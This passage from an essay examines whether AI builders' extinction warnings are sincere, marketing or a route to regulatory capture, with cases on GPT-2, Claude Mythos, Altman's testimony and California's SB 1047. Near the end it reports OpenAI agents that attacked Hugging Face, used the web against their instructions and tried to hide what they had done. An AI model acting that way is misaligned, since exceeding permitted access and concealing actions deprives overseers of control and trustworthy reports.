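Musk read Bostrom's book in the summer of 2014 and recommended it on Twitter, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). That October he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). He also thought governments should start to regulate AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI safe, about five times the combined yearly budgets of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes.

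Musk had already invested in DeepMind and in Vicarious, a start-up that International Business Times' *Elon Musk* describes as aiming for human-level intelligence in vision, language and movement. He said he invested to keep an eye on the technology, a motive that is impossible to check. Still, giving $10 million to safety research and asking for regulation would have been an odd way to promote two small holdings.

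In February 2015 Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. He opened a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to cause a disaster but less likely to kill everyone. Following Bostrom, whose book he praised, he argued that a machine might wipe people out without malice, as people wash bacteria off their hands. He didn't know whether to expect such a machine in ten years or a hundred.

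Altman could be flippant too. That June he told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015) reported the remark in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*. Galef also wrote that Altman had just invested in a company working on AI safety and would spend $100 billion on such research if he were president.

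By then Altman had decided to build AI himself. In a May email to Musk, which came out years later in a lawsuit, he wrote that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit, promising to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". They planned to spread the technology widely. According to Elektor's *OpenAI*, Altman wanted everyone to have access to AI so that it would not belong to one entity "a million times more powerful than any human".

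Other people who feared AI were horrified by the plan. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an earlier essay by Alexander, compared it to posting instructions for a nuclear bomb to every household so that no country had a monopoly. In his parable, a bomb built slightly wrong destroys half the planet. Sharing AI protects people from a tyrant who owns it all but makes accidents more likely, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom were mainly worried about accidents. Fear of AI gave Altman and Musk a reason to build it, but they couldn't learn from fear alone how to build it safely.

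Amodei and several colleagues followed the same reasoning when they left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to make AI systems more reliable and easier to understand and steer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first large investment round, of $124 million. He had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and been an early investor in DeepMind. Founders who shared Tallinn's fears had a better chance of getting his backing, so selection affected who got funded as well as who chose to build AI.

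### How selection produces worried founders

As an invented example, suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom worry about extinction. Suppose also that a worried researcher is six times as likely as the others to found a frontier company, because her belief in powerful AI makes the project seem worth trying as well as dangerous.

| Invented figures | Worried | Not worried | Whole field |
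|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Average estimate of the chance of extinction | 20% | 1% | 4.8% |
| Chance of founding a frontier company | 3% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Founders | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Worried people are 20 percent of the field but 60 percent of the founders. In odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{worried} \mid \text{founder})}{P(\text{not worried} \mid \text{founder})} = \frac{200}{800} \times \frac{0.03}{0.005} = \frac{1}{4} \times 6 = \frac{3}{2}$$

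In this example, the founders' average estimate of the chance of extinction is 12.4 percent, more than two and a half times the field's. Hiring can also favor worried researchers. If they are three times as likely as others to take jobs at these companies, they will make up about 43 percent of the research staff. Both differences arise without anyone changing their mind, learning anything new or lying.

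The result depends on assuming a sixfold difference, and nobody has measured the real one. The histories of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it was large among early founders, but three companies whose founders knew each other make a small sample. Selection should also have weakened once ChatGPT showed there was money in AI, which gave people with no particular view about superintelligence a reason to join. One example is Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French company Mistral in 2023 and has said he doesn't believe in AGI, likening talk of it to talk of God. Ilya Sutskever is an exception, since he left OpenAI in 2024 to start a company called Safe Superintelligence.

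Selection also keeps out the most frightened people. Yudkowsky once tried to build AI first and safely, but he came to think that anyone who built it soon would probably kill everyone. The people who went ahead were worried about AI but thought they could make it safe. In 2013, for example, Amodei expected that people would be able to inspect an AI's reasoning, correct it step by step and turn it off. Someone who expects that can fear AI and still found an AI company. So the leaders may be more alarmed than most of their field and still too confident in their own plans.

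### What the founders' fear is worth as evidence

In the invented example, 60 percent of founders are worried, regardless of whether AI is dangerous. Someone who hears only from the founders and assumes they are typical experts will overestimate how worried experts are. Any evidence about whether AI is dangerous lies in the reasons 200 researchers were worried to begin with.

The founders' reasons for fearing AI overlapped heavily. Musk and Altman both recommended Bostrom's book, and Altman thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser for reading drafts of his 2015 posts. Agreement among people who read the same book and each other's drafts is much weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view independently, so a sceptic would do better to read Bostrom's argument than to count the executives who accept it.

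A change of mind is more informative than a long-held worry. If someone who was always somewhat worried becomes much more worried after a particular event, having selected him for his worry doesn't explain the increase. Amodei went from doubting Yudkowsky's scenarios in 2013 to asking for a slowdown in 2026, and he gave reasons that other people can examine. Someone already inclined to worry may read too much into an incident, but that is a smaller problem than the selection itself.

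Hinton and Bengio provide better evidence of this kind, because they did not enter AI out of fear. They had worked on neural networks for decades when they raised the alarm in 2023, and both said that the speed of recent progress had changed their minds. Hinton was already worried in 2015. When Bostrom asked him that year why he did the research, he admitted that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, but said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The main change in 2023 was in his view of when human-level AI would come and whether people could control it.

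Even so, two converts are a small sample, and LeCun, who saw the same progress, did not convert. Reporters are also more likely to write about a famous scientist who becomes frightened of his own work than about one who carries on as before.

### Outsiders who moved inside

Selection explains part of the anomaly that builders' warnings pose for the panic models. The alarm about extinction began with outsiders, as expected under those models, and was in print before any of today's leading AI companies existed. Some of the people it persuaded went on to build AI. A sociologist studying the alarm in 2009, when Legg was speaking to 50 people in London, would have found a small group of campaigners and enthusiasts with no industry behind them.

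But crusaders don't usually go into the business they warn about. A temperance campaigner would not have opened a distillery, because running one distillery carefully does nothing about the drunkenness that the others cause. Legg's remark about the first powerful AGI explains why AI builders differ. If the first such machine determines what happens to everyone, a worried person may do more good by building it than by campaigning against it. The panic models don't account for people who believe they can prevent a danger by being the first to build the technology that poses it.

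The dates also count against the simplest version of the advertising account, in which companies invented the fear to sell their products. Altman published his post ten months before OpenAI existed and more than seven years before ChatGPT. Legg had nothing to sell his audience in 2009. Amodei's early record is weaker evidence, since he spent much of the 2013 meeting arguing the other side, but it shows that the subject interested him long before he could make money from it.

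A founder can believe something for years and start repeating it more often once it helps with recruiting or fundraising, so early statements of fear don't settle how a company uses that fear later. In January 2016, for example, someone emailed Musk an essay comparing OpenAI's plan to handing out nuclear bombs. OpenAI's research director, Sutskever, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." Both men were worried about AI, and both could see that a public promise made partly out of that worry also helped with hiring.

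When Musk sued Altman in 2024, he alleged that Altman had won him over by playing on his fear of AI. If that is true, Musk's fear helped Altman before OpenAI had a product by bringing in the co-founder who gave the most money in the early years. But Altman had already published his warnings under his own name three months before he emailed Musk, and they were close to what Bostrom's other readers were saying. He could have believed what he wrote and also known how to make it appeal to Musk.

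## How a danger warning could sell AI

Musk's complaint concerns one donor, but many critics now claim more broadly that the companies' public talk of danger helps them sell AI to customers and investors. They usually call this criti-hype, although Lee Vinsel coined the term to describe a mistake that critics make.

### Vinsel's complaint

Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word in his 2021 essay "You're Doing It Wrong" and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was complaining about critics who believed technology companies' grandest claims about themselves but called the results bad instead of good.

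One of Vinsel's targets was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media. In its dramatized scenes, an actor plays an algorithm that tries to keep a teenage boy staring at his phone. Facebook wanted advertisers to believe it had a similar power to predict and influence what people would do. Vinsel thought the filmmakers took that claim at face value.

Other writers made the same point about Facebook. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes Joseph Bernstein's argument that alarm over online disinformation "supports Facebook's sales pitch". If advertisements on Facebook could decide the 2016 American election, as some critics feared, they could surely sell products. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* recounts how the writer Cory Doctorow mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to investors.

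Vinsel's original targets included some builders, since several people in *The Social Dilemma* used to work for Google or Facebook, but they had left and were attacking their old employers. After ChatGPT appeared, writers began to make a similar complaint about companies that warn about their own products. In 2023 Brian Merchant wrote in the Los Angeles Times that AI doomsaying was everywhere and that OpenAI wanted it that way. Vinsel discussed criti-hype and AI on a Vice podcast. In September 2026 Richard Seymour wrote in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* that an industry's claim that its own product might wipe out humanity is "exactly what is meant" by criti-hype.

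Calling a company's warnings about its own technology criti-hype departs slightly from Vinsel's meaning and requires different evidence. To show that *The Social Dilemma* is criti-hype, an accuser has to identify the companies' sales claim, show that the film repeats it, and show that the product falls short of it. The charge holds even if the film-makers are sincere and earn nothing. When a company warns about its own technology, the accuser has to show that the warning brings in business, which takes evidence about buyers and investors, such as surveys or contracts. An accuser who thinks the company warns in order to win business also has to show that it would have said less without the reward, which takes evidence of its private thinking, such as emails. The public debate has produced little of either kind of evidence.

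The two uses also differ when a product works. If Facebook could control minds, Vinsel's objection to the film would fail. But a company's warning about a powerful product can still be an advertisement, since many advertisements are true. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue that AI is little more than elaborate autocomplete, according to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). If they are right, the warnings are criti-hype in Vinsel's original sense. A reader who finds the models highly capable has to reject that argument, but can still suspect the companies of using the warnings to sell their products.

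### From danger to a sale

Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails". On this account, a warning about AI's danger suggests that AI is powerful and therefore useful, which leads people who hear the warning to spend money on it.

A danger warning makes a product seem powerful only if listeners think the product is dangerous because it is capable. That is a fair inference about a machine that might outwit humanity, but many products are dangerous for other reasons. Bad brakes, for example, make a car dangerous without making it faster. *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (Marx, 2026) describes a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's first ChatGPT account over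 violent scenarios, but a second account stayed open, and the chatbot helped plan the attack. The story makes ChatGPT look dangerous and OpenAI look negligent, but it doesn't make ChatGPT look powerful.

A company that warns in order to sell should therefore talk about the dangers that make its product look powerful. The record is mixed. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point to Altman's testimony to Congress in 2023. Despite what he had written in 2015, he told a very large audience about privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy, but left out extinction, the danger that would have made AI look most powerful. Two weeks later, however, he signed the extinction statement.

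A powerful technology also isn't necessarily useful for everyday work, as the hydrogen bomb shows. The inference from power to usefulness works better for AI because one model does many jobs, and a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it. But the warnings of extinction are mostly about future models, so a firm that wants software to process invoices learns little from them about the models it can buy today. Builders also warn that nobody knows how to control such future models, which could put off buyers, since most buyers want a machine that does what they tell it.

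Investors are a better audience, because they pay now for profits that may come years later. Recruits and reporters want other things again.

| Audience | What a warning might lead them to think | What might put them off |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A machine this capable could do our work | It might damage our systems or expose us to lawsuits |
| Investors | Its owners will control an enormous market | An accident, a strict law or a halt could wipe out the profits |
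| Recruits | The work matters and needs careful people | Helping to build it might be wrong |
| The press | Extinction is a bigger story than new software | Readers may tire of it, and reporters may start to investigate the company |

Merchant thought OpenAI had no need to worry about scaring off customers, because it was selling "fearsome power". But several things must happen before a warning produces a sale. Suppose 1,000 businesses hear a warning and half conclude the model is powerful. Half of those decide it would be useful to them, and a fifth of that group buy it for this reason. The warning has then brought in 50 customers. If more than 50 similar customers cancel because they no longer trust the model near their data, the warning has lost more business than it gained. These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that warnings can scare customers. Dispatches' *AI and Its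 Discontents* reports that Anthropic's concerns about one of its models, Mythos, scared the corporations that license its products.

Most companies don't advertise by warning that their products are dangerous. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford publishing a glossy report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious car makers exist. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, invents a company whose microwave ovens cook food perfectly but paralyse their owners, and whose salesman suggests that the owners can live on welfare.

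Danger does help sell some products. Hot sauce makers put skulls on the label, and record labels have courted moral panic. The danger is part of the fun, and it falls mostly on people who chose it. An office manager choosing software isn't looking for a thrill, and an AI that kills everyone would also kill people who never bought it. The comparison with Ford is imperfect too, because a truck that catches fire is badly made, while the AI in the warnings is dangerous partly because it works so well.

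AI companies' commercials suggest that they don't expect fear to appeal to ordinary customers. Serazio studied more than seventy advertisements for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Some invited viewers to let AI organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or handle a eulogy. Companies control the content of their commercials, so if warnings of doom sold subscriptions, some would presumably have used them there. The argument that warnings help sell AI is more plausible for investors, who don't base large investments on commercials.

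A company can also advertise its AI's capability without mentioning extinction, by publishing test scores, demonstrating the model or letting people try it free. So a warning is useful as advertising only if it adds something to these methods.

A danger warning might make a company's claims about its product more credible. People discount a seller's praise for his own product, but they may believe a reluctant admission. "Our model is the best in the world at breaking into computers" sounds like a boast, while "we are afraid to release our model because it is so good at breaking into computers" sounds like a confession, though both make the same claim about the model. This depends on listeners taking the confession at face value, so the warnings become less effective as more people suspect they are marketing. That accusation was common by 2023, and the warnings grew louder afterward, which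 is hard to explain if the companies wanted only credibility from them.

### Lying, self-deception and accident

Someone who calls the warnings marketing may mean that company leaders are lying. On this view, the leaders don't believe AI could kill everyone, or think it much less likely than they say, and they warn about it because doing so helps sell AI. The best proof would be private messages in which they laugh at what they say in public. Anyone making this charge also has to explain why Altman published his fears before he had an AI company.

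Another version of the argument doesn't assume that anyone is lying. People who work on a technology every day, own shares in it and hear their friends call it the most important invention in history may come to overrate everything about it, including the harm it could do. Their fear would be sincere but distorted by their interests. To test this, one could compare the views of people with different stakes, or the same person's views before and after his stake changes.

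The mildest version is only that a sincere warning can advertise a product by accident. Any honest warning about a capable product would fit this claim, so it is almost impossible to refute and barely an accusation. A reader could accept it completely and still be just as frightened of AI.

Serazio makes the mild charge that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Coxon had insisted that his fears were not a marketing stunt, and Serazio answers that the risks and the rewards of selling shares to the public can both be real. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* similarly calls executives' early warnings "as much a sales tactic as they were an earnest prediction".

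Seymour moved between versions of this argument within days. Just after Coxon resigned, he posted that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and that people in the industry had spent more than a decade on it "as a PR game", which amounts to calling them liars. In his Jacobin essay of September 16, he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He focuses instead on how well the belief serves the industry by making its work seem supremely important and worth enormous investment. This version is closest to self-deception. He also calls Hubinger's statement "officially sanctioned", though Hubinger made it on his own account and the company may have tolerated it without asking for it.

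Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, published *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) in Zeteo the same day. The full headline ends with "So It Can Fill Its Pockets", and the subheading says that stories of escaped AI agents generate press and impress potential investors. This reads as a charge of deception. Nine days later, Marx wrote on his own site that people in the technology industry had been "slowly deluding themselves" for more than a decade, and that the story "conveniently" made their products look more capable than they were. People can't easily lie about something they have deluded themselves into believing, so the later essay makes a weaker, more plausible charge.

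Editors often write headlines, and a headline that accuses someone of lying attracts more readers than one about self-deception. Critics of the industry therefore have their own incentive to overstate. This incentive doesn't show that they are wrong, and the same is true of Amodei and his shares.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer all three versions in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, where they argue that executives' schemes have no bearing on how a smarter-than-human machine would behave. They have no wish to defend the executives, and say they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish and advised Amodei against building ever larger models. They grant that a profit motive is weak evidence of how far to trust a chief executive.

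Seymour argues in his Jacobin essay that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers say that a model "wants" something because this helps them predict its behavior, but he thinks they then slip into treating the want as a real cause that can produce further wants, such as self-preservation. If he is right, the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction fails at an early step, whatever anyone's motives are.

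But a system can do harm without wanting to, as when a thermostat with a broken sensor overheats a house. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together and tried to hide what they had done, although their instructions forbade them to use the web. Calling this behavior a regularity instead of a goal doesn't make it less dangerous. Leigh Phillips described the attack in a reply to critics such as Seymour, published in Jacobin the next day. He accepted that past predictions of doom had failed, including fears of overpopulation and of a particle accelerator that would create black holes, but he used the story of the boy who cried wolf to argue that false alarms don't rule out a real danger.

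### GPT-2

When a company says a model is too dangerous to release, the theory that such warnings are advertising can be tested, because outsiders may later find out what the model could do. OpenAI said this about GPT-2, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, on February 14, 2019. It withheld the full model, the web pages it was trained on, and the training code, and released a version 8 percent of the full size.

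OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), whose authors include Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, gives the reasons for withholding the full GPT-2 model. They feared that people would use it to write fake news and spam, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse and fraudulent emails, but they didn't mention extinction. They called the decision an experiment that might be wrong, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. They also reported that GPT-2 wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar subjects it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time. They ended their discussion of these dangers by telling anyone excited about the work that OpenAI was hiring.

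Some researchers called OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 a publicity stunt. *OpenAI's GPT-2* (Lowe, 2019) sets out their theory that OpenAI knew reporters preferred stories about dangerous AI and withheld the model to get such coverage. The coverage would make OpenAI famous and its safety work seem more valuable, and fame would bring donations, which it then depended on as a non-profit. Lowe noted that OpenAI had clearly sought coverage, since it had given journalists access to GPT-2. Some of the resulting articles were "quite apocalyptic", which shows how the press can exaggerate a warning about spam.

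Lowe had interned at OpenAI and knew some of the people involved. He believed they were sincere, but he wrote that nobody could rule out influence and money as their main motive. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm, and that July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it. This fits the theory, but Microsoft also had an obvious reason to invest in a laboratory that had just built an unusually good language model.

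EFF, a digital rights group, had a different complaint. It thought hinting at dangers without backing them up was risky, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model.

Evidence for some of the dangers came later. Cornell researchers found that readers took GPT-2's articles for real news nearly as often as articles from The New York Times, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). A centre that studies extremism adapted the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy. When OpenAI released the full model in November, its detector caught about 95 percent of the model's text, which OpenAI considered too unreliable for the detector to be used alone.

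So GPT-2 could do roughly what OpenAI had said it could. But the full model, which OpenAI held back longest, produced text only slightly more credible than that of a version half its size, which had been public since August. People in the Cornell survey rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the smaller version's. Five other groups had reproduced the full model by then, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Vanya Cohen, who helped recreate it, had only recently finished a master's degree. He argued that withholding the model mainly slowed research on detecting fake text.

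In Vinsel's original sense, then, GPT-2 was a poor example of criti-hype, because the capability was real, even though the harm didn't appear. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised OpenAI's intentions but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had withheld the larger versions of its own text generator for a time. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had also decided not to release a large GPT-2 model. Their caution doesn't prove that OpenAI was sincere, but it shows that people with no stake in OpenAI's fame found the worry reasonable at the time.

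### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

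Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had a model as capable. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

Altman called Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos "clearly incredible marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to announcing a bomb and adding that "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". The comparison fits in one way, because Anthropic made both the danger and the protection. But Anthropic was giving away $100 million, not charging it. Altman was also a competitor, and his own company later restricted its best hacking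 models to vetted users.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". But he thought the caution was justified this time, and he checked part of the story. He found that OpenBSD's developers had published a repair on March 25, and that the code around it was indeed about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of widely used free software who had nothing to do with the launch. One of them, the leading Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, said that AI-generated bug reports had been obvious rubbish until about a month earlier, when "the world switched" and the reports became good. He was talking about AI tools in general, so his remark makes Anthropic's claim more believable but doesn't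 confirm what Mythos could do.

More direct evidence came in May, when Anthropic reported that Mythos had flagged 6,202 flaws in free software as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. So the model overestimated the severity of a fair number of flaws, but few of its reports were false.

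Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. The British government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic chose which results to publish, and some of its partners, including Amazon and Google, own stakes in the company. Still, Mozilla gains nothing by exaggerating the number of flaws in its own browser.

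This evidence refutes the claim that Anthropic used fear to sell a power the model lacked. It does not settle whether the restriction was also a sales campaign, and the speed of the general release makes some suspicion reasonable. On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such models. On June 9, after nine weeks of publicly describing how formidable this class of model was, it put one on general sale at its highest price yet. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the new product, Fable 5, used the same underlying model as its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

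Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to sell such models widely once it had the safeguards. Fable 5 passed risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, and Anthropic accepted that it would sometimes divert harmless ones too, which made the product worse for some paying customers. Anthropic also gave up nine weeks of general sales, though scarcity can build demand. A sincere company and a cunning one could both have followed this timetable. Internal messages about why Anthropic chose June and independent tests of whether the safeguards worked would help to tell them apart.

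Mythos's danger is unusually easy to connect to its usefulness, because both came from the same skill. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access through which qualified security professionals could get its strongest models with fewer restrictions. A browser maker has good reason to buy a model that can break into browsers, but the risk that a model might cause human extinction gives no one a reason to buy it.

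## How a danger warning could bring political advantage

A warning of extinction may not help sell software, but it can influence legislators, and companies can profit from their decisions. Critics describe two ways this could happen. One is regulatory capture, in which large companies benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The other is distraction, in which talk of a future catastrophe draws lawmakers' attention away from harm that AI is doing now. We can check for capture by reading the rules and seeing who lobbied for them, but distraction is harder to detect because the evidence would be the absence of laws that might otherwise have passed.

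### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, hoping to talk regulators out of expensive mistakes. To his surprise, some people from the regulated industries were afraid he would get rid of the costly rules. He explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close that day. A politician can please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists' reasons.

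Bootleggers want less competition, so they would support a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle therefore looks in the details of a law for businesses that would gain from it. He is suspicious when a law prescribes a particular technology, treats newcomers more strictly than existing firms, or exempts whatever is already in place. In 1977, for example, Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. This pleased most environmental groups. It also pleased producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because their western competitors lost the advantage of selling a cleaner fuel.

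Sometimes a limit on output is enough to benefit a company in the restricted industry. When the government closed millions of acres of federal forest to protect the northern spotted owl, lumber prices soared and the timber company Weyerhaeuser's quarterly earnings rose 81 percent. That gain did not depend on whether the owl needed protection.

A rule can favor large firms because much of the cost of obeying it is fixed. Suppose a safety law costs any company $5 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on compliance, and a start-up with $20 million would spend 25 percent. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing, and a company just above the limit pays 1 percent. The strength of the regulatory capture charge therefore depends heavily on who is exempt.

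### Andreessen's version

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), applied Yandle's model to AI in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the fear of AI a "full-blown moral panic". His Baptists were people who truly believed that AI might destroy humanity. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" from start-ups and open models. He thought the bootleggers usually win, citing the banking reforms after 2008, which left the biggest banks bigger.

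On a podcast the next month, Andreessen said that "big companies" wanted rules that would keep anyone without "fleets of lawyers" from entering the AI business. His firm would not say which companies he meant, according to Confino (2023) in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*. Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, one of the biggest companies, which was giving away its models for others to build on.

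Andreessen offered a separate explanation for builders who warn, quoting the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". This charge of vanity could apply to Hinton, whom the cartel theory does not fit. Andreessen also classed as bootleggers anyone who takes a salary or a grant to criticize AI. By that standard, an investor in AI companies who argues against regulating them is also a bootlegger. Andreessen conceded that exposing people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer.

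Yandle's bootleggers keep quiet and leave the moral argument to the Baptists, but Altman and Amodei give much of the warning themselves. By 1999 Yandle had noticed bootleggers "in Baptist costumes", such as corn growers who defended their subsidy for ethanol fuel by citing global warming. Those growers were warning about fuel that other people sold, whereas Altman and Amodei warn about the technology their own companies build.

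### Altman in Washington and Brussels

The best evidence for the capture theory is Altman's testimony on May 16, 2023, when he asked a Senate subcommittee to consider licensing AI models "above a threshold of capabilities". Licensing is a classic barrier to entry, and OpenAI was then the leading company. When Senator Peter Welch compared the proposal to licensing nuclear reactors, Altman called it "a great analogy". Asked about the concentration of the industry, he said it had both dangers and benefits, including fewer companies for the government to watch.

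But Altman himself raised the problem of small firms. In Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, he says that the pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google", and that he doesn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, though they would still have to follow some rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, agreed and explicitly warned of regulatory capture. So everyone in the room had heard of the danger, and the proposed remedy was to exempt small developers. The exemption would protect a start-up that builds a tutoring app, but not one that wants to compete with OpenAI, which would need a license as soon as its models were good enough.

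IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. IBM was not among the leaders in building the largest models, so her proposal suited IBM about as well as Altman's suited OpenAI.

Altman later changed his position. In May 2025 he told the Senate that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) described as very different from his earlier testimony. If he asked for licenses in 2023 mainly to shut out competitors, he gave up that plan just as competition was increasing.

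OpenAI had been lobbying for lighter duties in Europe all along. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, revealed documents from its campaign over the EU's AI Act, which puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though customers might use it in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google had made a similar case. According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), they wanted the heaviest burden to fall on companies that apply AI to something risky, rather than on the often larger companies that build general-purpose models.

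The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. It gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, and OpenAI had encouraged lawmakers to create that category, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights read the paper and concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for", International Business Times reported.

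The paper is good evidence that OpenAI acted in its own interest, but poor evidence that it used alarm to capture regulators. In it, OpenAI told European officials that its model was less dangerous than they feared, and it sought to shift duties onto its customers, not its rivals. The paper also predates ChatGPT and Altman's testimony, so it doesn't show him saying opposite things in the same month. It fits the simpler suspicion that a company can win a reputation for welcoming rules by asking for them in general while resisting the particular rules that would bind it.

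### Two California bills

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, provided a test of that suspicion. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, it would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Cheaper models were exempt, so start-ups and most university laboratories had little to fear from the main provisions.

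Before the vote on SB 1047, Fortune (2024) reported a worry that regulation would serve "a select few AI model developers", and named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta as examples. But Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill and that xAI supported it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, objected to the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. Kwon argued that catastrophic risks were a national security matter for the federal government, and that the bill might drive engineers out of California (OpenAI, 2024). He listed three bills in Congress that the company supported. They would have backed a federal AI safety institute, shared research resources and paid for education, but none would have required a license like the one Altman had proposed. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting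 catastrophic risks* reported that two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, accused the company of opposing regulation that Altman had publicly called for.

The bill also protected whistleblowers. The large companies said little about that part, even in long letters of objection, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

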